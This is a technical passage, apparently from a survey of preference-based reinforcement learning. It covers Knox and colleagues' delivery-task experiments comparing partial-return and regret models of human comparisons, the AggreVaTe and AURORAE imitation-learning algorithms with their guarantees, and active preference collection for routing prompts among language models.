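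Some trade-offs remain even without numerical rewards. The policy has to choose one dose even when the rule ranks neither dose higher, and its choice then depends on how the ranker generalises from other labels. Counting wins also has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum describe for language models. A dose that does slightly better on both measures in nine out of ten comparisons gets the label even if the patient in the tenth dies on it and would have survived on the other dose.

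### What the comparisons cost

In both experiments, a computer rather than a person supplied the labels by running the simulations and applying the rule. This made very large numbers of comparisons practical. Four doses form six pairs, and the program compared each pair ten times. Even with only one state per patient, 1,000 patients would require 60,000 comparisons per round. The method allowed up to ten rounds, each with new labels for the new policy.

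Fürnkranz and colleagues also compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For a given number of labels, the learner did about as well as before but needed more simulation. Running five actions in each of two states gives up to 20 comparisons, while running two actions in each of five states takes the same number of runs and gives only five. The first plan is better if simulation is the main constraint. If people have to judge every pair, the number of labels matters more, and the researchers found no clear way to reduce it in this experiment.

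The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state, which Fürnkranz and colleagues called a strong requirement. With numerical values, the Bellman equation lets a learner use its estimate for the next state instead of playing every attempt to the end. They knew of no equivalent for preferences, and said that one was needed for a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values step by step.

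*EPMC* (2013) gets more information from each judgement by using a preference between two complete attempts to estimate the relative values of actions taken along the way. On the two control tasks above and a third, it learned somewhat more slowly than a standard method with numerical rewards, but its final policies were either almost as good or better.

Another approach needs neither a simulator nor an annotator. In *Direct Value Learning*, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues taught a robot to follow another robot by starting it in the right place and letting both drive straight ahead. Small mechanical differences made the follower drift off course, so they assumed that each moment was better than the next. From 11 such runs, they learned a state value for the robot's camera images. Choosing actions with this value again required knowing where each action leads, so they shifted the latest image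 sideways to approximate the view after a turn. The robot then followed its leader for more than 60 time steps in about 40% of trials, although the leader now turned to avoid obstacles. In the training runs, it had lost its leader after an average of 53 steps, even though the leader drove straight ahead. A version trained to predict the elapsed time as a number did worse than the one trained only on the order. The labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are correct only in tasks where a good situation gets steadily worse under a careless policy.

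## What people's comparisons measure: the delivery-task experiments

Fürnkranz and colleagues knew exactly what each label in the chemotherapy experiment meant because a written rule produced the labels. When people provide the labels, researchers have to find out what they mean. In 2022, Knox and colleagues taught people a set of rewards, asked them to compare short stretches of driving, and checked which formula best predicted their answers.

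### The delivery task

A van moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. Any other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, with 1 added if the cell has a coin and 1 subtracted if it has a roadblock. Coins stay where they are, but driving back and forth over one can at best cancel the road penalty. Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most cells, because many real tasks are like this.

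The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The instructions described the rewards as sums of money and the goal as making the most profit. Participants drove the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two rules, and then played two episodes on the map used in the experiment. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could answer left, right, same or can't tell, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

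Of the 143 participants, 58 were removed for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs. Losing about two thirds of the participants is a lot, but a collision scores very badly under both formulas being tested, so removing people who preferred one doesn't obviously favour either formula.

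The researchers chose the pairs in two rounds. In the first, they listed every possible three-move segment and paired them all up, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They then sampled pairs that differed in various ways, including many on which the two formulas disagree. In the second round, they added pairs in which only one segment ended the episode, or both did but after different numbers of moves. They added these only to help the partial-return model, which had learned very badly from the first round.

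### Two models of a preference

The partial-return model says that people compare the rewards inside the two segments, $x$ and $y$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in x} r_t - \sum_{t\in y} r_t\Big).$$

The regret model says that they compare how far each segment's actions fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(x) = \sum_{t\in x}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(y) - \text{regret}(x)\big).$$

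If chance plays no part in where a move leads, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward plus the optimal value of the next state. The values of the states in the middle of the segment then cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(x) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{t\in x} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

The three terms are the segment's partial return, the value of the state where it starts, and the value of the state where it ends.

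Suppose the van is five moves from the destination on ordinary road. The highest total reward it can get is 46, since each of the first four moves gives a reward of −1 and the fifth gives 50. In one segment it drives two cells towards the destination, and in the other it drives two cells away and reaches a coin in the second cell.

| | Towards the destination | Away, onto a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
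| Optimal value of the last cell | 48 | 44 |
| Regret | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 | 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose the drive towards the destination with probability σ(−1) = 0.27, while the regret model predicts a probability of σ(3) = 0.95.

In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first car higher because the second has already been penalised for the scrape and the first hasn't yet crashed.

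The two models predict the same preferences when both segments start in the same state, both end the episode, and chance plays no part. When chance does play a part, buying a winning lottery ticket has, oddly, the same regret as buying a losing one, because the decision was the same.

### What each model can recover

Knox and colleagues prove that if annotators follow the regret model exactly, with or without noise, and label every pair of segments of a given length as often as we like, their labels determine which policies are optimal, though not necessarily the reward itself. An optimal segment has a regret of 0 and every other segment has more, so the highest-ranked segments contain exactly the optimal actions.

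Partial-return labels do not always reveal which action is best, even when annotators make no mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win some amount. Annotators will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is the better choice only if the win is worth more than 10.

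Noisy labels make it possible to infer how much the partial returns of two segments differ, but not whether a constant has been added to every reward. Such a constant changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the labels, but it may completely change the best policy. For example, if each step towards a goal has a reward of -1, adding 2 to every reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

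Because of this problem, the first attempt to learn from the delivery labels failed. With the 1,437 labels from the first round, the partial-return model produced a policy that scored −12.7, where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret model's policy scored 0.999 with the same labels. Pairs whose segments end after different numbers of moves solve the problem, because the extra moves count in only one of the two segments. When Knox and colleagues removed only those pairs from the full dataset, the partial-return score fell to −12.7 again.

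### How well each model predicted the labels

The researchers knew the rewards they had taught, so they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and test the predictions directly. They fitted only a scale factor, which acts as the noise level. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels.

| Model | Loss per label |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
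| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mix of the three terms | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.573 means it typically gave a probability of about 0.56 to the answer a person chose, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for a coin toss.

In the weighted mix, with the weight on rewards set to 1, the fitted weight was 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first. Under regret these weights would be 1 and −1, and under partial return both would be 0. People therefore gave nearly full weight to where a segment left the van, but corrected for where it began only about half as much as regret requires. A segment that started in a good position got some credit for its start, which is a known risk when segments start in different states.

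Regret also helped when the goal was to learn a reward function. With all the labels, both models led to near-optimal driving. When Knox and colleagues split the labels into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. They also ran simulations on 100 random grids, in which each model learned from labels it had generated. With 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids and the partial return model on 73.

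Fitting a reward under the regret model requires the optimal values for every candidate reward considered. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by storing 70 policies, each the best for some randomly chosen reward, and taking roughly the highest value that any of them achieved. This was slower than fitting a reward under the partial return model, and they say that choosing suitable policies may be difficult in more complex tasks.

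### Later experiments with people

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement with new participants and tried to change what the labels measured. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it. In two others, they trained people to use one of the formulas, then collected labels on either the delivery task or an unfamiliar spaceship task. In a fourth, they changed only the wording of the question. Each experiment had a control group whose answers they did not try to influence.

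The table shows how often the labels matched an error-free version of each model. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to steer towards that model.

| Experiment | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed scores | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
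| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Regret matched the control group's labels better in all four experiments. In the first, the question was "Which shows better behavior?", which may have encouraged people to judge the decisions. The other control groups saw the more neutral "Which path do you prefer?", and regret's lead was larger there.

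Changing the question also shifted people's labels, even without training. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved them significantly towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because the control group already leaned towards regret. After training, people who had learned the regret rule said they agreed with it more than people who had learned partial return agreed with theirs, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 out of 7.

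Labels that match the preference model more closely do not always produce a better reward function. People trained to use partial return on the delivery task followed it much more closely than the control group, yet the partial-return model learned worse rewards from their labels than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in recovering the reward.

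A final experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. A good decision could then have a bad outcome, so the researchers could separate regret from what they call the change in expected return. This is the reward collected plus the optimal value of the last state, minus that of the first, and it ranks a winning lottery ticket above a losing one. The researchers asked one group which path reflected better decision-making and another which path they would "prefer to start with", expecting the second question to draw attention to outcomes. Neither question moved people significantly towards the model it was meant to favour, and the second moved them towards regret. With ten people per group, the experiment doesn't settle whether people judge decisions or results when luck is involved.

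The human evidence is thin. It comes from overlapping research teams using grid worlds, and most of the 2025 groups had nine or ten people. In the wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention. The participants were judging by rewards they had just learned rather than by their own wishes. In the training and wording experiments, both segments in a pair began in the same state, so those labels can't be used to learn how people allow for different starts. The finding that has held up so far is that people consider where a segment leads as well as the rewards inside it.

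### Does the annotator have to know the best policy?

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the optimal values, and so in effect the optimal policy. An annotator who knew that policy could demonstrate it instead of giving preferences. Knox and colleagues accept that people will be worse at recognising optimal behaviour in domains they know less well. Training people to calculate regret also did not carry over to the spaceship task, where people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than people trained on partial return.

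A rough impression may be enough for people to judge regret without knowing the optimal policy. For example, they can tell that a car about to hit a wall is in a bad state. The delivery map was designed to make the best route hard to find, and regret still predicted the labels better than partial return did. This is a good reason to prefer regret to partial return, but it doesn't show that people judge future outcomes accurately.

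Another answer is to replace the optimal values with whatever the annotator expects. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people compare the bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t\in x} r_t + \hat V(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where $\hat V$ is the person's own belief about future reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) combines this score with the logistic link. Marklund and Van Roy show that a learner can still infer a person's goals from such choices, whatever the person believes about the future. That answers the objection for anyone who wants to learn a reward. It is less help to someone who wants to use the labels as values, because mistaken beliefs then become part of the scores. The formula also leaves out the starting state altogether, which the delivery labels contradict as much as they contradict regret, since the fitted weight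 was about halfway between the two.

*SP3O* only requires annotators to understand what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating, which they can learn by watching its segments and extrapolating. If this is right, a label can measure the action value of a particular policy, such as the teacher's. The delivery experiments can't test this, because all their values were calculated under the optimal policy.

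Showing people complete episodes also avoids the issue, because there are no later events to anticipate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in its simulations, citing the finding that partial return fits human judgements of segments poorly. The sum of rewards over a whole episode is a suitable basis for the label, but it is harder to tell which actions led to the preference.

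### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems assume partial return despite this evidence, and many of them work well. Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023. Both models add up the step scores in each segment and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two totals. The score is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage (the advantage under an optimal policy) under regret. The fitting procedure is the same, so if people judge by regret, a program meant to learn their reward function instead learns an estimate of the optimal advantage.

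The simplest way to use this estimate is with a greedy policy, which takes the highest-scoring action in each state. This requires no reinforcement learning, and contrastive preference learning later built the estimate into the policy itself. If the estimate ranks the actions correctly, the learner gets the best policy at once, rather than a single round of improvement on a teacher's policy.

The usual method treats the scores as rewards and runs reinforcement learning on them. If the scores are exact advantages, this also finds the optimal policy. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so no path can total more than 0, and only optimal paths total exactly 0. In the two-state task, the scores are −2 for safe, 0 for detour, −2.5 for left and 0 for right, so detour followed by right correctly has the highest total. The discount factor no longer affects which policy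 is best, because the best possible future is always worth 0.

These scores can be easier to learn from than the true rewards because each one immediately shows whether an action was a mistake. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grids, using advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated, error-free labels. Q-learning improved faster with the estimated advantages than with the true reward. But it still takes time and trials to find a policy that the program could have read directly from the scores.

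Using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning can cause problems when the best score in a state is not exactly 0. On ordinary road in the delivery task, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Driving one cell back and then forward again totals −2, so the detour lowers the total score. If 1.5 is added to every score, the scores fit comparisons of equally long segments just as well, but the same loop totals +1, and reinforcement learning would have the van drive back and forth forever. The greedy method still chooses the move towards the destination, since 1.5 is higher than −0.5.

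More generally, the learned policy never finishes the task if any loop has a positive total, because it can keep collecting reward, but it does finish if every loop has a negative total. Either behavior may be right, depending on the task. Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the scores in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated regret labels. The resulting policies performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction they had predicted from the loops. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal. Mistaking the advantage for a reward was therefore usually harmless in these tests, but the grids were at most five cells by two, and the researchers had no way to predict whether a learned score would contain a positive loop.

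Subtracting the highest score in each state from every score in that state removes the problem. In 90 small grids, the two uses then performed identically. But if people had actually judged by partial return, this correction could change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues prefer to extend the segments past the end of an episode with steps that have a reward of 0. In their tests, this moved the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way, and they warn that a bias towards finishing or not finishing often remains.

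The same reasoning has been applied to language models trained on comparisons of single responses. Developers commonly treat each response as a separate decision and ignore rewards from later turns in the conversation. This is hard to justify if the scores learned from the comparisons are rewards. If they are optimal advantages, they already account for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct and the program doesn't need to change. This interpretation requires annotators to consider how the rest of the conversation would go, and the experiments with the van provide no evidence that they do.

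## An expert who compares actions: the AURORAE algorithm

The delivery experiments did not settle whether people can judge an action by what a particular policy would do after it. If a teacher can do this for their own policy, their comparisons could replace the numerical action values that some training methods use. A well-known example is AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate"), which Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*.

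### Learning from a teacher's future costs

AggreVaTe extends DAgger, an earlier method for copying a teacher. In DAgger, the learner acts, the teacher names the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far, including those for states that its own mistakes led to. But DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive beside a cliff. The teacher is easy to copy once the car has gone over the edge, because the teacher would keep going straight, so a learner that tries only to minimize the number of disagreements may learn to drive off the cliff.

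AggreVaTe also takes account of what each mistake costs:

1. The learner follows its current policy up to a randomly chosen step.
2. At that step, it tries out an action.
3. The teacher takes over and finishes the episode.
4. The program records the total cost from the trial action onwards and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
5. The learner retrains its policy to choose actions with low recorded costs.

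Each recorded cost is a sample of the teacher's action value with the sign reversed. Driving off the cliff now gets a terrible score, even if the teacher is easy to copy afterwards. The learner can also surpass a poor teacher, since it looks for the action with the best outcome instead of the one the teacher would take. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) describes AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy iteration that starts from the teacher, which can be any policy.

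In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to neural networks by replacing the full retraining in each round with a small gradient step. They tested it on four simulated control tasks. In two of them, a trained network supplied the teacher's action values. The best learned policy beat the teacher by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link pendulum. In the other two, the program estimated each value from a single run by the teacher. The learner beat the teacher by 5.4% with a walking robot and reached 97% of the teacher's score with a hopping one.

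They also proved that a teacher's values can greatly reduce exploration. In their example, the learner moves down a branching tree, going left or right at each fork, and receives a cost only at the end. Without a teacher, the learner has to try the endpoints. If an optimal teacher gives exact values, the learner can rule out half of the remaining tree at each fork. The learner only needs to know which branch is better, so error-free comparisons would work equally well, and nine would be enough for a tree with 512 endpoints.

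AggreVaTe can fail if the teacher is much more skilled than the learner can become. Suppose a short road to the goal runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. A skilled teacher gets a low cost on the short road, so the learner takes it too and falls off because its policy can't steer as precisely. Ross and Bagnell point out that the learner would not take the longer road even if it could drive that one safely.

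The method's guarantee also doesn't apply to the last policy it produces. Cheng and Boots give a two-step task in which the policy is a single number, used as the action at both steps. The best number is 0. Starting from 1, AggreVaTe moves to 10, then 55, then 220, and the policy gets worse each time. Finding the best policy in the sequence means testing them all, which requires observed costs.

The training data also require observed costs, unless the teacher can state the expected future cost as a number. In many tasks where people use preferences, neither is available.

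### Comparisons in place of numbers

Sekhari and colleagues replace the number with a comparison. Their algorithm is called AURORAE, for "Active preference qUeRy fOR imitAtion lEarning". The learner interacts with its environment in episodes of $H$ steps and never observes a reward. At any step, it can ask the teacher which of two actions is better in the current state. The teacher prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

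$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \phi\big(Q^T(s,a) - Q^T(s,b)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a known link function. The theory requires the differences to lie between −1 and 1, so larger values have to be scaled down.

| Method | What the teacher provides | Observed rewards or costs | Can the guarantee cover surpassing the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The right action in each state | Not needed | No |
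| AggreVaTe | The rest of the episode, or a number for its cost | Needed, unless the teacher gives the number | Yes |
| AURORAE | Which of two actions is better | Not needed | Yes |

Unlike the preference-based policy iteration of Fürnkranz and colleagues, AURORAE doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any state, because the teacher predicts the outcomes.

### Deciding when to ask and what to compare

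AURORAE builds on AURORA, a simpler algorithm for tasks in which each round has a single decision. AURORA's learner starts with a set of functions, each of which gives a possible value for the difference between any two actions in any state. In each round, the learner takes the following steps.

**Rule out functions.** A regression routine predicts the difference before each comparison and updates itself afterwards. Let $\hat f_i$ be its prediction function at comparison $i$. The learner keeps every function $f$ that has stayed close to these predictions:

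$$\sum_{i} \big[f(s_i,a_i,b_i) - \hat f_i(s_i,a_i,b_i)\big]^2 \le \beta.$$

The threshold $\beta$ is large enough that the true function very probably stays in the set.

**List the candidate actions.** Each remaining function has a favourite action in the current state. These favourites are the candidates.

**Decide whether to ask.** If there is only one candidate, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks for a comparison.

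**Choose the pair.** At first, the learner draws both actions at random from the candidates, with equal probabilities. It also keeps a running total of how much it might have lost by doing so, based on the largest disagreement among the remaining functions in each round. When this total passes a limit, it starts to favour actions that its current predictions rate highly. If the scores are differences in a hidden reward $r$, it draws each action other than the predicted best, $\hat a$, with probability

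$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,[\hat r(s,\hat a) - \hat r(s,a)]},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours the better ones. The predicted best action gets the remaining probability. For example, suppose there are three actions, $\gamma$ is 20, and two of them trail the predicted best by 0.1 and 0.5. The learner draws these with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.08 and the predicted best with probability 0.72. Because it makes the two draws independently, it sometimes compares an action with itself, which gives no information.

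For example, suppose a state has two actions and three possible functions, which put the first action ahead by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The first function is true, the regression routine already predicts 0.5, and the threshold is 8. Each comparison adds 0.64 to the third function's total, so the learner rules that function out after 13 comparisons. The remaining two functions give different sizes for the difference, but both put the first action ahead, so the learner stops asking for comparisons.

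The threshold in the proof is much higher. With the linear link $\phi(d) = (d+1)/2$, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, it is more than 700. Ruling out the third function would then take over 1,100 comparisons, so the learner would ask in all 1,000 rounds. Yet a majority of nine labels would identify the better action about 95% of the time. The threshold is so high because the guarantee has to hold in every round, whatever states come up. The theory shows how the number of questions grows, but anyone running the algorithm would have to choose a smaller threshold.

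### One learner for each step

For an episode of $H$ steps, AURORAE runs $H$ copies of AURORA, one per step. Each copy receives only the states that the learner reaches at its step, and it has its own set of functions because an action's value can depend on how many steps are left. At each step, that step's copy proposes two actions and decides whether to query the expert about them. If it has only one candidate, it proposes the same action twice. The learner then carries out one of the two proposals at random and moves to the next state.

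As in DAgger and AggreVaTe, the teacher answers questions about states that the learner itself reaches. The teacher has to imagine taking over and finishing the episode after each of the two actions, but doesn't have to actually do so.

### How far the learner falls behind or gets ahead

Sekhari and colleagues add up the learner's shortfall from the teacher over all episodes. They call this total regret, although it is different from the regret of a segment in the delivery experiments. With high probability,

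$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[V^T(s_{i,0}) - V^{L_i}(s_{i,0})\big] \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(H \min\left\{\sqrt{KN\beta},\ \frac{K^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta}\right\}\right) - \mathrm{Adv}_N,$$

$$\text{number of questions} \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(H \min\left\{N,\ \frac{K^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}\right).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, and $K$ the number of actions.
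- $L_i$ is the learner's policy in episode $i$, and $s_{i,0}$ is the state where that episode starts.
- $\beta$ is the threshold for ruling out functions. It usually grows only logarithmically with $N$.
- $\Delta$ is the gap, the smallest lead that the best action has over the second best in any state, measured by the teacher's action value.
- $d$ is the eluder dimension. Roughly, it is the length of the longest list of comparisons in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. It is small for linear functions with few features, but if every state has to be learned separately, it grows with the number of states.
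- $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The first option in each minimum applies to every task. Under it, the bound on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes make the bound on the average shortfall about ten times smaller. The second option applies when there is a clear gap and hardly grows with the number of episodes. The bound covers all episodes together, so the learner's policies are good on average and nobody has to test them to find a good one.

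The subtracted term measures how far the learner can get ahead of the teacher:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{L_i}\Big[\max_a A^T(s_{i,h},a)\Big].$$

The second term sums the teacher's advantage for the best action in each state the learner visits. This advantage is never negative. If the teacher often chooses badly in these states, the term grows steadily with the number of episodes and eventually outweighs the first term. The total shortfall then becomes negative, meaning the learner has earned more reward than the teacher.

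The proof applies the performance difference lemma to a single episode. Adding and subtracting the value of the best action in each state gives

$$V^T(s_0) - V^L(s_0) = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_L\Big[\max_a Q^T(s_h,a) - Q^T(s_h,a_h)\Big] - \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_L\Big[\max_a A^T(s_h,a)\Big].$$

The second sum is the subtracted term. In the first sum, each step is a separate one-decision problem with the teacher's action value as the reward. AURORA's guarantee therefore applies to each step, and adding the resulting bounds over all steps gives the factor $H$.

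For a single decision, the gap $\Delta$ limits how many comparisons the learner asks for. If more than one candidate action remains, some remaining function favours an action that isn't the best. The true function puts the best action ahead of that one by at least $\Delta$, while the other function doesn't put it ahead at all, so the two disagree by at least $\Delta$. The eluder dimension limits comparisons of pairs on which the remaining functions disagree this much to about $4\beta d/\Delta^2$. When only one candidate remains, it is the best action, so the learner loses nothing by not asking.

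Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, for single decisions, no algorithm can keep its shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{KN}$ on every task, and that any algorithm achieving this rate needs on the order of $K/\Delta^2$ questions on some tasks. AURORA's dependence on the gap $\Delta$ is therefore about as good as possible, but its dependence on the number of actions $K$ might be improved.

The two-state task shows that the bound doesn't guarantee that more learning will raise the return. AURORAE's learner ends up taking safe and earning 1, against the teacher's 0.5, and the subtracted term equals this gain. Suppose the learner has settled on an action in state 1 but is still comparing safe with the detour. It takes each about half the time, earning 1 from safe and 3 from the detour followed by right, for an average of 2. Once it learns that the teacher prefers safe, its average return falls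 to 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a return above the teacher's.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that teachers judge each action by the reward they would get if they took it and then carried on as usual. The guarantee can fail if they judge differently. Suppose the teacher in the two-state task always goes right after the detour and so earns 3. If this teacher compares actions by their immediate reward, the learner will take the safe action and earn only 1. If the teacher judges by the best possible continuation, the learner does better than the theorem guarantees, because it learns the optimal action in each state.

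To surpass the teacher, the learner needs a more unusual teacher, one who judges actions accurately but sometimes takes one action while preferring another. A teacher who always took the action with the highest value under their own policy would already be optimal and could not be surpassed, because another round of policy improvement would change nothing. In the two-state task, the teacher goes left but says that right is better.

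This is plausible when acting is harder than judging. Someone steering a robot may be too slow to choose the right movement but able to pick the better of two afterwards. Sekhari and colleagues similarly say that comparing two actions is often much easier than naming the best one. It is less plausible when the teacher's mistakes come from ignorance, because the teacher will probably make the same mistakes when comparing actions, and the learner will copy them.

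The second assumption is that the learner's set of functions contains the true one. If it doesn't, the learner may rule out all the functions that favour the best action and stop asking while it is still wrong. AURORAE's guarantee, unlike AggreVaTe's, has no term for the error that remains when no available policy fits the teacher's values well. The assumption also removes the problem of the road between the cliffs, because a learner that can represent the teacher's values exactly can also steer like the teacher. A small neural network might not be able to. Even with a large one, finding all the functions consistent with the data is impractical, so a program would have to approximate this step.

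Preferences also have to be transitive, meaning free of cycles. This is guaranteed if they come from differences in action value, but real people's preferences may contain cycles.

The last assumption is a gap between the best action and the second best in every state. A single tie, such as two equally good ways round an obstacle, violates it. For single decisions, Sekhari and colleagues show what happens without a gap. The square-root bound on the shortfall still holds, and for any $\varepsilon$ above 0, the number of questions is at most of the order of

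$$\frac{N_\varepsilon^2\,\beta}{K} + \frac{K^3\beta^3 d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $N_\varepsilon$ is the number of rounds in which the gap is no more than $\varepsilon$. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$, so the best choice of it applies. But close decisions make this bound useless very quickly. If only 100 of 10,000 rounds are close, $N_\varepsilon^2$ is already 10,000, and since $\beta$ is usually larger than $K$, the bound exceeds the number of rounds.

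This reflects a weakness in the rule for asking. When two actions are equally good, no amount of data rules out either one, so the learner keeps asking about them even though the choice makes no difference. A teacher would probably want the learner to stop asking once the possible loss was small.

### Later attempts to ask fewer questions

Sekhari and colleagues ran no experiments and left practical versions of their algorithms to future work. The closest later systems use only part of their approach.

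In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) applied a similar idea to language models, treating each response as a single decision. They proved bounds for an algorithm that assumes a linear reward and a gap. They then built a practical method, ADPO, on top of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. ADPO requests a human label only when the model is uncertain which response is better, and otherwise uses the model's prediction as the label. It outperformed DPO with half as many human labels. But the proofs do not cover ADPO, and when the model is confident but wrong, it trains on an incorrect label.

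For tasks with many steps, *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) reduced the number of questions by up to 96% on simulated robots, while matching or exceeding the teacher's reward. But the teacher has to name an action, as in DAgger, rather than compare actions. The learner requests a label only when a state is far from those already labelled, and it finishes its episodes before asking, so the teacher doesn't have to take control in real time. This distance rule is much easier to compute than AURORA's, which depends on whether the remaining functions disagree about the best action, and it avoids endless questions about ties. However, the learner may ask about an unfamiliar state where the right action is obvious, or skip a familiar one where the best action is still in doubt.

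### Estimating a policy's value from comparisons

AURORAE finds good actions without estimating how good a policy is. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) does estimate how good a policy is, for single decisions. In prompt routing, a program decides which of several language models should answer each prompt. The prompt is the state and the models are the actions. An action has no later consequences, so its value is the quality of the answer. The program has a fixed budget of comparisons and is judged only on the policy it recommends at the end.

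After a short period of random comparisons, the program estimates the probability $\hat m$ that one model beats another on the current prompt. It then picks pairs with probability proportional to $\hat m(1-\hat m)$, the variance of the answer. The variance is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 for a pair where one model wins 90% of the time, so the program picks the even pair nearly three times as often.

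Next, it converts the win probabilities into Bradley-Terry scores $\theta$, with one reference model fixed at 0. With equal weights on all pairs, it picks the scores that make each model's predicted average win rate match the estimated one. This works even if the preferences contain cycles, although the scores are then only the best fit.

A simple estimate of a routing policy's value is the average score of the models it picks. Any error in the win probabilities then passes straight into the estimate. Roy and colleagues correct for this by using the difference between each new answer and the program's prediction of it. With only two models, the corrected score of the second one is

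$$\hat\Gamma = \hat\theta + \frac{Y - \hat m}{\hat m(1-\hat m)},$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the second model wins and 0 if it loses. The prediction $\hat m$ uses only earlier comparisons, so the answer itself can't influence it.

Suppose the program estimates that the second model wins 60% of the time, but the true rate is 75%. The program's score is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, while the true score is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Each win adds 0.4/0.24 = 1.67 to the score and each loss subtracts 0.6/0.24 = 2.5. With 75% wins, the average correction is +0.63, which brings the estimate to 1.03 and removes about 90% of the error.

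With more than two models, the program also divides each correction by the probability with which it chose that pair. A pair that it picks only 5% of the time then counts 20 times as much when it does come up, which stops the choice of questions from distorting the result. A matrix spreads the correction over the scores of all the models. The estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is the average corrected score of its choices,

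$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat\Gamma_i^{\pi(s_i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The program recommends the policy with the highest estimate.

Roy and colleagues prove that the recommended policy's expected shortfall from the best available policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Because the correction removes most of the error from the estimated win probabilities, these can converge more slowly without changing the policy's rate. Such slow convergence is common with flexible models such as neural networks. The proof assumes that no model wins almost always or almost never. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the correction improves the estimate of the best-fitting scores, but it doesn't make those scores a true measure of quality.

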